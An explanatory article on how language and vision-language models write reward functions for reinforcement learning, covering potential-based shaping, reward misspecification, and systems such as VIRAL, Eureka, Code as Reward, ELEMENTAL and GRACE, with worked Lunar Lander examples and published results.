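# Reward functions written by multimodal language models, and the risk of specifying the wrong goal

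## Reward functions and how they can misstate a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a larger total. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. Engineers have mostly written that rule by hand, as code, which is slow because they have to pick quantities to reward, train the agent, watch it do something odd, and change the code. Since 2023, researchers have handed much of this work to language models, which write the reward function from a description of the task. Newer systems also show the models a picture of the goal or a video of the trained agent.

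An agent learns to do whatever its reward function rewards, which may differ from what the user intended.

### Landing between two poles

In Lunar Lander, a simulated task from the open-source software library Gymnasium, a spacecraft falls towards a moon's surface, where two poles with yellow flags mark a landing pad. *VIRAL* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that writes reward functions from text and images. The paper defines success in one test as a safe landing between the two poles.

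At each step the agent receives the state of the simulation. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page lists eight numbers in this state: two for the craft's position, two for its velocity, one for its angle, one for its angular velocity, and two that record whether each leg touches the ground. The agent then fires the main engine, fires one of the two side engines, or does nothing. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each state. A run lasts until the craft crashes, flies out of view or comes to rest. A trajectory is the record of a run, as numbers or as video.

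Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return of a run is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The formula uses the expected return because each run starts with a random push, so the same policy earns different totals on different runs.

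The most literal reward function for this goal gives 1 when the craft has landed between the poles and 0 at all other times. Such a sparse reward is very hard to learn from, because an agent that starts out firing its engines at random will almost never land. Nearly every trajectory scores 0, and a near miss scores the same as a wild one. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, compared sparse and dense rewards on twelve simulated tabletop tasks for robots. Agents trained only on a success signal reached an average success rate of 0.17, compared with 0.74 for agents trained on the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards, which give credit for progress along the way.

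Designers therefore add terms, and the usual form is a weighted sum:

rₜ = w₁r₁,ₜ + w₂r₂,ₜ + … + w_K r_K,ₜ

Each component measures one thing, such as closeness to the target or fuel use, and its weight w sets how much it counts. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant of the landing task, returns the components as four separate numbers, for the landing or crash, the progress reward, the main engine's fuel use and the side engines' fuel use. Whoever writes the sum has to choose the right quantities, get their signs right and balance their sizes, and a term that looks sensible alone can undermine another. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review not yet peer reviewed, describes a trade-off in which the sparse reward is often the most faithful to the task, but each term that makes learning easier adds another way for the reward to differ from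 it.

### Shaping, and what the theorem protects

Shaping means adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. A well-known problem is that an agent can collect these rewards repeatedly without getting closer to the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm tried to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

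The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a simple example of the fault, using a row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step to the right makes the reward 2 for a step right and leaves it at −1 for a step left. Going right and back again therefore gives a total of 1, and an agent that repeats this long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

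The repair is to charge for the way back what the way out paid. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the bonus for moving from s to s′ be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If γ = 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each position to the right in the row, a step right still earns 2, but a step left now earns −4. The round trip earns a total of −2, the same as without any bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal, whatever Φ is. To see why, consider the sum of the bonuses along a trajectory. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The later terms cancel in the same way, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's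 return from a given start by the same amount, which preserves the whole ranking of policies.

Ng and colleagues also showed a weaker converse: without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus that lacks this form is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, though it may still be harmless in a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later identified all the reward changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

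The guarantee covers only the policy that is best in principle, and a real training run may stop well short of it. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, adding the bonus is equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates of how much return each action will bring. A good potential is therefore in effect a good initial guess. The ideal potential would be the best return obtainable from each state, but knowing those values would make training largely unnecessary. Practical gains can also be modest. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal improvements in learning speed over ordinary shaping, although the potential-based terms were much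 more robust to changes of scale.

More important for automated reward writing, the theorem protects the original reward but doesn't help if that reward is wrong. When a language model writes a whole weighted sum from one sentence, there is usually no original reward to protect.

Lunar Lander's own reward is a good example of how the goal can slip into the shaping. In Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the source file of an earlier version of the task, the potential is

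Φ = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 for each leg on the ground

The reward for each step is the change in Φ, minus 0.3 for firing the main engine at full power and 0.03 for firing a side engine. (The formula in the file omits γ, a shortcut that Parr says people sometimes take.) The reward for the last step is +100 if the craft has come to rest and −100 if it has crashed or left the screen.

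The craft earns the +100 for coming to rest anywhere, on or off the pad. Only the distance term in Φ refers to the pad. The theorem assumes that every run ends in a single final state with one fixed potential. Under that assumption, Φ would cancel out and the agent could land wherever it lost the least reward. In the file, the final potential depends on where the craft stopped, so the "shaping" term is the only part of the reward that favors landing on the pad.

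The reward function only weakly favours landing between the poles. On a scale where the centre of the screen is 0 and the edge is 1, the poles stand 0.2 to either side of the centre. On level ground, a craft that comes to rest at 0.25, outside the poles, scores about 10 points less than one that comes to rest at 0.15, between them. The landing at 0.25 is a failure under the definition of success that Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues used.

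### Proxies, reward hacking and specification risk

Distance from the pad is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the user wants. Reward functions contain many proxies because code can only compute with quantities the simulator provides. A proxy does no harm as long as it ranks behaviours as the user would. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve that ranking.

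Training tests how well the proxy ranks behaviour, because it searches for whatever scores well, including behaviour that nobody thought of when they chose the proxy. Reward hacking occurs when the agent scores well on the written reward but fails to do what the user meant. (Researchers have also given stricter, formal definitions.) It differs from plain failure to learn, which is visible in a low score, as when a lander crashes after too little training.

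For example, Lee and colleagues told a simulated humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. They trained the robot on a reward function from Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model writes the reward code. The robot threw the package to the target instead. The benchmark counted this as a success because it checks only whether the task's end state has been reached, but a person who wanted the package delivered intact would not have.

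Specification risk is the risk that optimising a written objective will produce behaviour the user did not intend. The term covers the thrown package as well as more ordinary errors, such as a reversed sign or a forgotten condition. It is a property of the objective before training, when nobody has yet seen how the agent will behave.

### The reward design problem

Anyone who watches the video can see the thrown package, but the success rate doesn't reveal it. This is the main reason for using models that accept visual input. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Given a screenshot of Lunar Lander with an arrow drawn on it and a question about the path the arrow marks, it returns a sentence or two. A video-language model works with video. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues give theirs a recording of the trained agent, and it returns a written description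 of what the agent did. Another model has to turn such a description into code before it can serve as a reward, although the answer may also contain a number, such as a score from 1 to 5, that a program can use directly.

Lee and colleagues state the task of the whole system as a search problem. Find the reward function R* that satisfies

R* ∈ argmax_R S(L(E, R), I)

In the formula, L is the learning algorithm, which takes the environment E and a candidate reward function R and returns a trained policy. S is a score function, which compares the policy's behaviour with the instruction I and returns a number. The instruction may be text, video or something else. The best R is the one whose policy gets the highest number, regardless of how sensible R itself looks.

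The formula extends a definition from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who separated the reward that drives learning from the fitness by which an outside observer evaluates the agent. They defined the optimal reward function as the one with the highest expected fitness over a range of environments.

One experiment by Singh and colleagues shows why the reward function needs to be separate from the fitness measure. An agent in a six-by-six grid gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst, although thirst was not part of the fitness measure. A good reward function can look quite different from the goal it serves, so reading its code is a poor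 way to judge it.

The result now depends on S, which somebody also has to specify. Lee and colleagues assume that S is fixed. In their tests, the score for following the instruction comes from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which rates five videos of each policy four times each on a five-point scale. VIRAL lets the user supply a success function, a short program that returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues acknowledge that such a program may check less than the prompt specifies. For example, if the prompt is to land along a red path drawn on an image, the function may return 1 for any landing. A search that maximises this score would then not favour reward functions that make the policy follow the path.

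So S is a proxy too, and part of the specification risk has moved from the reward function to the score. This can still be worthwhile, because it is usually easier to judge whether a finished landing was right than to assign a reward to every step of the descent. Whether it is worthwhile in a given case depends on how much of the instruction S covers.

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) used recurrent neural networks to turn language into shaping rewards for Atari games. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3 to assess an agent's behaviour against a user's description of the desired behaviour and supply a yes-or-no reward. This could require repeated calls to a large model during training, and someone had to describe the agent's behaviour in text. From 2023, several groups instead had the model write reward code, in systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward. This code runs quickly in the simulator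 without further calls to the model, and people can read it. The early systems took only text as input. VIRAL, in 2025, added annotated images and video descriptions, and Reward Design Agent, in 2026, uses a vision-language model to assess the trained policy visually and score each part of the task separately.

The process currently starts with a goal prompt in words, pictures or both. A model acting as critic may first interpret the prompt, and a model acting as coder then writes the reward code. A learning algorithm trains a policy on that code, often on several candidate versions in parallel, and a fitness score is used to choose the best. A model or a person then reviews the policy's behavior and describes what went wrong, and the coder rewrites the reward for another round. The process ends when the score is high enough or the planned number of rounds is complete.

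## Turning a written goal into reward code

VIRAL takes up to three inputs. The user writes a goal prompt, such as "Control the ego vehicle to reach a high speed without collision", which Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues used for a simulated motorway. VIRAL adds a text description of the environment from Gymnasium's documentation. An optional success function shows the model more exactly what counts as finishing the task.

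The critic goes first and uses step-back prompting, in which a model reasons about a problem in general terms before giving a detailed answer. For a lander, it might note that any safe descent requires slowing down before contact, staying level and ending up over the target. The coder receives the result as a prompt and writes the reward function in Python. When the goal is given as text, one model can play both roles, and in one test Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues used the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for both. They gave it no examples of finished reward functions, because users would find these hard to provide. VIRAL runs the coder's function and returns any error message to the coder for another attempt. This check doesn't detect code that runs but rewards the wrong thing.

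The finished function takes the current observation and two yes-or-no values, for success and failure, and returns a number. These inputs limit what the reward can express. None of the eight numbers in Lunar Lander's state shows which engine is firing, so the function can't directly penalize fuel use. It also can't compute a potential-based bonus, which depends on two successive states, unless the code stores the previous observation.

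Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues don't report how much the step-back stage helps. Some evidence comes from *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), which describes an older Google DeepMind system with a similar division of labour. One model describes the desired motion in words, and a second turns the description into code. When the researchers removed the first model and asked for an open drawer, the second model's code often rewarded the drawer for being open but left out bringing the robot's hand to the handle. Reasoning in words first seems to recover steps that the user took for granted, though a model's assumptions can also enter the objective at this early stage.

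### What the model knows about the environment

A lot depends on how the coder learns which quantities the simulator can measure.

Eureka gives the model the environment's source code. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) explain in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that the model then has to work out which variables matter and what they mean. For Lunar Lander, the source code would give the model a lot of information, including even the positions of the poles. But variable names can mislead, and a model that infers meaning from them may reward the wrong quantity. Cardenoso and Caarls add that the code may be badly designed or proprietary, or may not exist if the environment is a real machine.

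In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an expert writes a short outline of the environment as Python classes. The outline lists the available attributes of the robot and the objects, with data types and comments. For example, the gripper has an openness between 0 and 1. The prompt also lists the typical parts of a reward: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal state, a penalty on large actions, and any further constraints that the instruction implies. A person has therefore already decided what information the model can use and roughly what form the reward should take.

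The outline can still leave gaps. It describes an object's "pose" as its position and orientation, but doesn't say which point on the object the position refers to. In a sample that Xie and colleagues published for the task "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters," the reward for height peaks when the cube's centre reaches the goal height. The expert's function measures from the underside, so it counts the cube as lifted only when its centre is 2 cm above the goal height. The generated code runs without error, but its target height is slightly too low.

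VIRAL's description of the environment covers only the observations. This requires the least work from the user and suits any environment with decent documentation. However, the model has to match each position in a list to its meaning. In Lunar Lander, confusing the third number with the fourth would swap horizontal and vertical speed. The model also has to guess whatever the list omits. Lunar Lander's eight numbers include the craft's position but not the positions of the poles, so the model can't determine exactly what "between the poles" means unless another part of the prompt specifies it.

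Cardenoso and Caarls also used text descriptions in their system, LEARN-Opt, and handled the matching problem by having a model first write out which position holds which quantity. Their simulator had no official documentation for its environments, so they adapted Gymnasium's pages and added information from the source code. This meant someone had to read the code, even though the reward-writing model never saw it.

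### Filling in a template or writing free code

Yu and colleagues gave the model far less freedom than these systems do. They wrote the reward function themselves and let the model choose its settings:

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target ψᵢ. For torso height h, for instance, rᵢ is h − ψᵢ. The function nᵢ converts this difference into a size that is 0 when the robot is on target, and wᵢ is the term's weight. The researchers picked the terms and the default weights, such as 1.0 for a four-legged robot's torso height and 0.1 for its sideways roll. The model sets the targets and can switch terms off.

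In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, one language model responds to an instruction by completing a form with entries such as the height of the torso, the direction the robot faces and how high each foot should lift. A second model turns the completed form into calls to a fixed set of functions, and its prompt forbids it to invent new ones. For the instruction "Sit like a dog", code on the paper's project page sets the torso at 0.15 metres, half its standing height, tilts it up by 45 degrees and keeps all four feet on the ground. The instruction contains none of these numbers. The prompt includes a rule for such cases: "If you are not sure about the value, just use your best judgement."

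The system passes the reward to a planner, which keeps recalculating the robot's best next movements, instead of training a policy. Yu and colleagues report that it reliably handled 90 per cent of 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a robot hand, compared with 50 per cent for a baseline in which the model called ready-made movement skills. For each task, they drew ten responses from GPT-4 and ran each one 50 times.

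The advantage of a template is that a person has checked every term in it, but it can't express a word that has no matching term. The terms for the robot hand cover the position and orientation of objects and how far a drawer or tap has opened, but not speed or force, so "put the apple in the bowl" and "put the apple gently in the bowl" would lead to the same reward. When the researchers moved to a real arm, they found that the planner's movements were too violent for the hardware, so they designed an extra term to penalise fast motion, in effect adding "gently" by hand.

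In *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (Perez, Proux and colleagues, 2023), people write the parts of the reward that every pick-and-place task shares, such as a bonus for lifting the object, and the model writes only the part specific to the task. Perez and colleagues found this more efficient than asking the model for the whole function, given the limits of the models at the time.

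Xie and colleagues let the model write free code, mainly so that it could use conditions. With an if-statement, a reward can give credit for lifting only after the robot has grasped the object. To test how much conditions matter, they deleted the if-statements from expert-written rewards, leaving a plain sum of terms like the one in the template. Robots still learned three simple tasks (lifting a cube, picking one up and turning on a tap) about as well as they did with generated code, but they failed on three harder ones. Since experts wrote the terms, the missing conditions are the likely cause. However, the comparison used reinforcement learning, and a plain sum may work better with a planner like the one Yu and colleagues used.

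### A reward for landing gently, line by line

Suppose a user asks for a policy that will "land gently between the poles". The function below illustrates the form that VIRAL uses, but no system generated it. Success means the craft has come to rest between the poles, and failure means it has crashed or left the screen.

```python
1   def reward(obs, success, failure):
2       x, y, vx, vy, angle, spin, left, right = obs
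3       r = -1.0 * (abs(x) + abs(y))
4       r -= 0.5 * (abs(vx) + abs(vy))
5       r -= 0.3 * abs(angle)
6       if left and right and abs(x) < 0.2 and abs(vy) < 0.1:
7           r += 10
8       if success: r += 100
9       if failure: r -= 100
10      return r
```

Lines 1 and 2 only name the inputs. The other choices look like this:

| Line | What the user said | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
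| 3 | "between the poles" | The exact centre beats every other spot between the poles, and height counts as much as sideways distance |
| 4 | "gently" | Speed costs something throughout the descent, at half the rate of distance |
| 5 | nothing | The craft should stay level |
| 6 | "gently", "between the poles" | Both legs must be down, and a vertical speed under 0.1 is gentle |
| 7 | nothing | A gentle touchdown earns 10, at every step while it lasts |
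| 8, 9 | "land" | A crash is exactly as bad as a landing is good |

The user stated none of the eight numbers in the function. Only one, the 0.2 in line 6, is a fact anyone could look up, because the source file fixes the position of the poles. The rest are judgements. For instance, the equal and opposite values in lines 8 and 9 imply an attitude to risk. Ignoring the smaller terms, an agent that could either attempt a landing or hover for a reward of 0 should attempt the landing whenever its chance of success is above one half, but the owner of an expensive spacecraft might want much better odds.

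The code implements "gently" in two ways, and neither is quite right. Line 4 penalises speed high above the ground, where the user probably doesn't care about it. Line 6 checks the vertical speed whenever both legs are on the ground. A craft that drops hard and then stands still fails this check on impact but passes it a moment later, so it still gets the bonus. The code would need the speed just before contact to measure how gentle the touchdown was.

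Line 7 has a worse fault. A run ends when the craft comes to rest, and the agent then receives the 100. Until then, the agent earns 10 for each step the craft stands between the poles without quite coming to rest. At a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the 100 by one step gains about 10 and loses about 1 to discounting, so the agent does better by firing a side engine now and then to keep the run going. The same mistake produced the bicycle that rode in circles.

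Published code contains similar mistakes. A sample reward function from Xie and colleagues for opening a cabinet door gives a reward of 1 at every step when the door isn't moving, even if the door is closed and hasn't been touched. The expert's function gives this reward only once the door is open.

### How well the generated functions train

Xie and colleagues compared generated rewards with expert-written ones on 17 simulated tasks for robot arms. Ten came from Meta-World, a benchmark of tabletop jobs such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Seven came from ManiSkill2, which includes stacking cubes and pushing a swivel chair without tipping it over. An early version of GPT-4 wrote the functions, either from the description alone or with one worked example. The system chose the example with the most similar instruction from a library, excluding the expert's code for the task being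 attempted.

On 13 of the 17 tasks, agents trained on generated code matched or beat agents trained on the expert's code in success rate and speed of learning. On four tasks, the generated code did better on one of these measures. The comparison favoured the expert code, because the researchers tuned the learning algorithm for it and kept the same settings for the generated code. But Meta-World had been public for years, so GPT-4's training data may have included the benchmark's expert rewards. The researchers didn't test for this.

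The six locomotion tasks are useful here because they had no expert-written rewards to copy. They included flips for a one-legged hopper, and lying down and waving a leg for a four-legged "ant". Success rates ranged from 94 to 100 per cent over 100 runs of each task, but the researchers judged success by watching videos, so these figures are less reliable than the ones for robot arms. The instruction "Control the Ant to lie down" was ambiguous. The published code rewards a low torso, little movement and small forces, but doesn't specify which way up the ant should be. In one case the ant lay the wrong way up, and the researchers fixed this with a comment from a user.

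A worked example usually helped, mostly by showing the model how to divide a task into stages, but it sometimes led to worse code. When the model had an example, its code for opening a cabinet door left out a reward for the change in the door's position, and agents learned more slowly than with the code it wrote without an example. The code written with the example still beat the expert's function, partly because it also skipped the last stage, in which the robot steadies the door, so it may not be better for a user who wants the door to be still.

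These results, from 2023 and 2024, depended heavily on the language model. GPT-4 did better than the open models Llama 2 and Code Llama on most of the Meta-World tasks. By 2025 the gap had narrowed enough for Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues to build VIRAL entirely from open models, and they describe the model that writes the code as comparable to GPT-4.

In newer work, Cardenoso and Caarls ran both LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five control tasks, using gpt-4.1-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Every run went through five rounds of eight candidate functions and kept the best. On all five tasks, the average run of either system still ended with a reward function that did worse than the simulator's default. The best of ten runs was often good. LEARN-Opt's best function beat the default at balancing a pole, making an ant run and opening a cabinet. These results come from a small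 model on different tasks, so they don't overturn the earlier result of 13 out of 17, but they suggest that a user who generates one reward function and trains on it risks getting a poor one.

The same experiment offers only weak evidence that a model can write good reward functions without the environment's source code. LEARN-Opt worked from text descriptions and Eureka from source code, and LEARN-Opt's best functions were about as good as Eureka's or better. But the systems also choose between candidates differently, and the text descriptions drew on the source code.

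## Goals given as images, sketches and videos

A user might need several sentences to describe a path in which the lander swings in from the left and straightens up over the pad, but could draw it as one line. A picture can also mark a region with an irregular outline, or show a posture such as kneeling, which in code would require a number for every joint. Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024) argue in *ELEMENTAL* that people often have preferences they can't fully put into words but can show in a demonstration.

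Pictures leave other parts of the goal unspecified. A still image of a craft standing between the poles doesn't show how fast it came down. It shows the terrain and the craft's tilt but doesn't indicate which of these the user cares about. If a task has several stages, a picture of the end result doesn't show their order.

### Sketches that have to pass through words

VIRAL accepts an image with or without text, and the user can draw arrows, write labels or mark areas on it. Only the critic needs to process the image, and Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues chose Llama 3.2 Vision, a fairly small open model, for this role. The coder works from the critic's text, so they can choose it purely for its programming skill, but anything in the drawing that the critic doesn't describe is lost.

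Suppose the user draws a red line from the top left of the screen down to the pad. The critic might write "approach from the upper left in a smooth arc". The coder then has to choose a curve in the simulator's coordinates, and many curves fit that description. A list of points along the line would be more exact, but the critic would have to convert positions in the picture into coordinates correctly. VIRAL's error check won't catch a poor description.

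The coder can write a faulty reward even from an exact description of the line. If the code only penalises distance from the line, a craft can hover anywhere on it without penalty. To reward progress along the line, the code would have to keep its own record of the path flown so far. The success function may not help, since it may accept any landing. On average, raters judged that agents followed image prompts less well than text prompts.

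### Programs that read the image

Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Code as Reward*, had the vision-language model write code that processes images directly. The user supplies a picture of the start and a picture of the finished task, with no written goal. GPT-4 then answers a fixed series of prompts:

1. From the starting picture, it writes a script that finds the agent by shape, edges and colour.
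2. It lists the important objects, looks at the final picture and infers the goal.
3. It splits the goal into a set number of subtasks.
4. For each subtask, it names the relevant object, writes a script to find that object, and writes another script that returns True once the subtask is complete.

One of the test environments, DoorKey, is a grid in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. The generated code identifies the agent as a red triangle, the key as a yellow shape with more than four corners, and the door as a yellow rectangle. It counts the key as collected when it has disappeared from the image, and the door as open when its outline has shrunk from a square to a thinner rectangle.

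A model can infer the wrong goal from a picture. In a published conversation about a robot arm, red cubes and green bowls, the model first suggested that the task was to match each cube to a bowl of the same colour. After seeing the final picture, it repeated this idea but added that the specific goal was to put red cubes into green bowls. Its first plan for a completion check still required matching colours, so the correct end state would have failed. The model dropped that condition a few prompts later, but stating the goal in writing would have avoided the confusion.

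Venuto and colleagues test each script before training an agent on it. Their verifier runs the script on 2 trajectories from an expert and 100 from an agent acting at random. To pass, the script must mark every subtask as complete in both expert trajectories, and each subtask as complete in fewer than 10 per cent of the random ones. If a script fails, the model tries again, and after five failures they prompt it to use only simple shapes or colour. Most scripts passed within a few attempts, though one for finding an M-shaped block failed 11 times.

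The random trajectories helped expose faulty checks. In one DoorKey attempt, the model counted the key as collected whenever the agent was near it. This check was true in 43 per cent of random trajectories, so the verifier rejected it, and the model eventually replaced it with the check for whether the key had disappeared. In another case, a script treated scattered blue blocks as a single object, whose centre often lay inside the target square before the robot had done anything useful.

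Venuto and colleagues point out that the verifier can pass a script that detects only one of several red blocks. An expert puts every block in a bowl, so the script returns True on the expert's trajectories, and a random agent rarely moves even one block. But the script would reward an agent for moving one block and ignoring the rest. The researchers didn't see this happen, and they suggest also requiring that the goal become true only near the end of the expert's trajectory. More generally, a script can pass on 100 random trajectories and still be easy to exploit, because random agents don't search for loopholes as training in effect does.

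People assembled the scripts into one reward function, which gives a fixed reward for each subtask and then checks for the next. Each subtask is rewarded only once per run, so the agent can't gain by repeating it. In the training experiments, the system added these rewards to the environment's own sparse reward, which still defined success. Agents with the extra rewards solved the larger version of DoorKey within a million steps, and agents with only the sparse reward did not.

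On three harder tasks with a robot arm, Venuto and colleagues did not train agents on the generated rewards. Instead, they used the rewards to score four existing policies, from random to expert. The rewards separated the weak policies from the strong ones, but on two of the tasks they barely separated the expert from a version of it that acted randomly 30 per cent of the time. Venuto and colleagues also kept object colours fixed in every environment, because the scripts depend on colour. Shadows, overlapping objects and a robot that is nearly the same colour as its target cause problems.

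### Fitting a reward to demonstrations

A demonstration shows the speed and order of actions, which a picture of the finished task can't. However, infinitely many reward functions can explain the same demonstration, so inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer a reward from behaviour, need some way to narrow the choice.

In ELEMENTAL, a vision-language model names the features that matter, and an algorithm fits their weights. The model receives the environment's code, a text description and pictures of the demonstration. For walking tasks, the picture overlays several moments in one image, with shading to show time. For tasks with a robot arm, it is a set of four frames chosen by robotics experts, who thereby decide which stages the model sees. The model writes a function φ(s) that returns a list of features, and the reward is

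R(s) = θ · φ(s)

where θ holds one weight per feature. The algorithm trains a policy on the current weights, compares it with the demonstrations and moves the weights in the direction

E_demo[Σ φ(s)] − E_policy[Σ φ(s)]

Each term is the average total of the features over a run. If a lander's total speed is higher than the demonstrator's, the weight on speed falls, and the next policy flies more slowly. The demonstration thus provides the number for "gently", which a coder would otherwise have to guess. After training, the model receives the policy's and the demonstrator's totals and revises the features.

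This corrects the weights but can't supply a missing feature. If φ leaves out the speed just before contact, no choice of θ can directly reward a soft touchdown. The totals also discard order, so two runs that visit the same states in a different sequence have the same totals.

Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine simulated robot tasks with GPT-4o and five demonstrations per task. It beat Eureka on eight, with an average improvement of 42.3 per cent. That average counts one task as a gain of 100 per cent because Eureka never produced code that ran for it. Without that task, the average calculated from the published scores is about 35 per cent. Each score is the best of three runs. The demonstrations came from policies already trained by reinforcement learning, so the tests don't show how well the method copes with a person's clumsier examples. ELEMENTAL took 168 minutes per task,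 compared with 68 for Eureka.

The evidence that the pictures helped is mixed. When the researchers removed them, the score for opening a cabinet fell from 0.36 to 0, and the score for a dexterous robot hand fell from 2.71 to 0.03. But they also tried pictures of irrelevant behaviour, such as a robot falling over, while still fitting the weights to good demonstrations. With these pictures, the robot hand scored 2.33, and a pole-balancing task scored 269, up from 234 with the correct pictures. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model extracts meaningful information from good pictures. The cabinet result supports this, but with three runs per task, some of the other differences could be chance.

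Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, dropped the task description altogether. Their system starts from expert trajectories and random ones, and a language model writes several candidate reward functions that should give high values to the expert's states and low values to the rest. The fitness of a candidate r is

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_negative[log(1 − D(s))]

where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)), and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the action a in state s. D can be read as the estimated probability that a state came from the expert. The model then sees a candidate's code together with states that it scored badly, and writes an improved version. The system keeps the fittest candidates and repeats. It can also train an agent on the best one and add the agent's trajectories to the negative examples, which goes some way towards closing the gap in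 a verifier that tests only random behaviour.

On BabyAI, a set of small grid-world tasks, eight expert trajectories per task were enough for the evolved code to perfectly rank expert states above negative ones in data it hadn't seen. The number of expert examples mattered more than the number of negative ones. Accuracy was 0.59 with one expert trajectory and eight negative ones, but 0.95 with eight expert trajectories and one negative one.

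A reward function can rank recorded states perfectly and still work poorly in training. Sapora and colleagues wrote new BabyAI levels that no model could have memorised. In one, the agent has to open a matching door. Agents trained on the evolved reward succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. On another task, the first evolved reward was correct but gave so little guidance that agents got stuck. The researchers then asked the model to reshape the code so that the reward rose steadily along an expert trajectory, and agents learned the task.

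The results on simulated robots are also more mixed than the claim in the paper's summary that GRACE matches or outperforms the baselines on all tasks. The table below gives average returns. GAIL and AIRL are older methods that train a neural network to tell the expert from the agent, and here they were given 200 expert trajectories.

| Robot | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | AIRL |
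|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2143 | 2106 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2072 | 2229 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 5707 | 6085 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 5809 | 5921 | 6521 | 6512 |

GRACE does worse on the humanoid, whose state contains by far the most numbers. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble reading long lists of numbers. In a version of the paper dated January 2026, they add that GAIL's score on the humanoid falls to 4772 when it has only ten trajectories, so the older methods' advantage there depends on plenty of data.

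The choice of negative examples can also leave a wrong reward undetected. For tasks in an Android phone's clock application, the negative trajectories came from other applications, such as the calculator, so code that only recognised the clock application would separate the two sets quite well. As an optional defence, the model can pick out the states that complete the task and treat the others as negative. Agents trained on the evolved rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, so the problem doesn't seem to have been serious here, but a user who chose examples less carefully could run into it.

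### Using the vision-language model as the reward

Some goals are hard to express in code. To reward a neatly folded cloth, a program would have to track many points on the fabric, whereas a person can judge the fold at a glance. Researchers can instead have the vision-language model judge an image of the result and use its output as the reward.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CLIP, a model that converts images and sentences into vectors in such a way that a picture and its caption end up close together. If **s** is the vector for the current image and **g** the vector for the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

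R(s) = **s** · **g**

They also tried a version that uses a second sentence for the neutral scene, such as "a humanoid robot" beside the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". If L is the line through the two sentences' vectors, the reward becomes

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(**s**) + (1 − α)**s** − **g**‖²

The projection discards parts of the image that are unrelated to the difference between the two sentences, and α sets how strongly it does so. At α = 0, the formula reduces to the plain cosine.

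With the plain version and one sentence per task, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight postures perfectly, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. One of the researchers judged success from videos. The robot put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of runs and never crossed its arms. Both postures look a lot like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't tell them apart. (The eighth posture, standing on one leg, may be impossible for a robot with round feet.)

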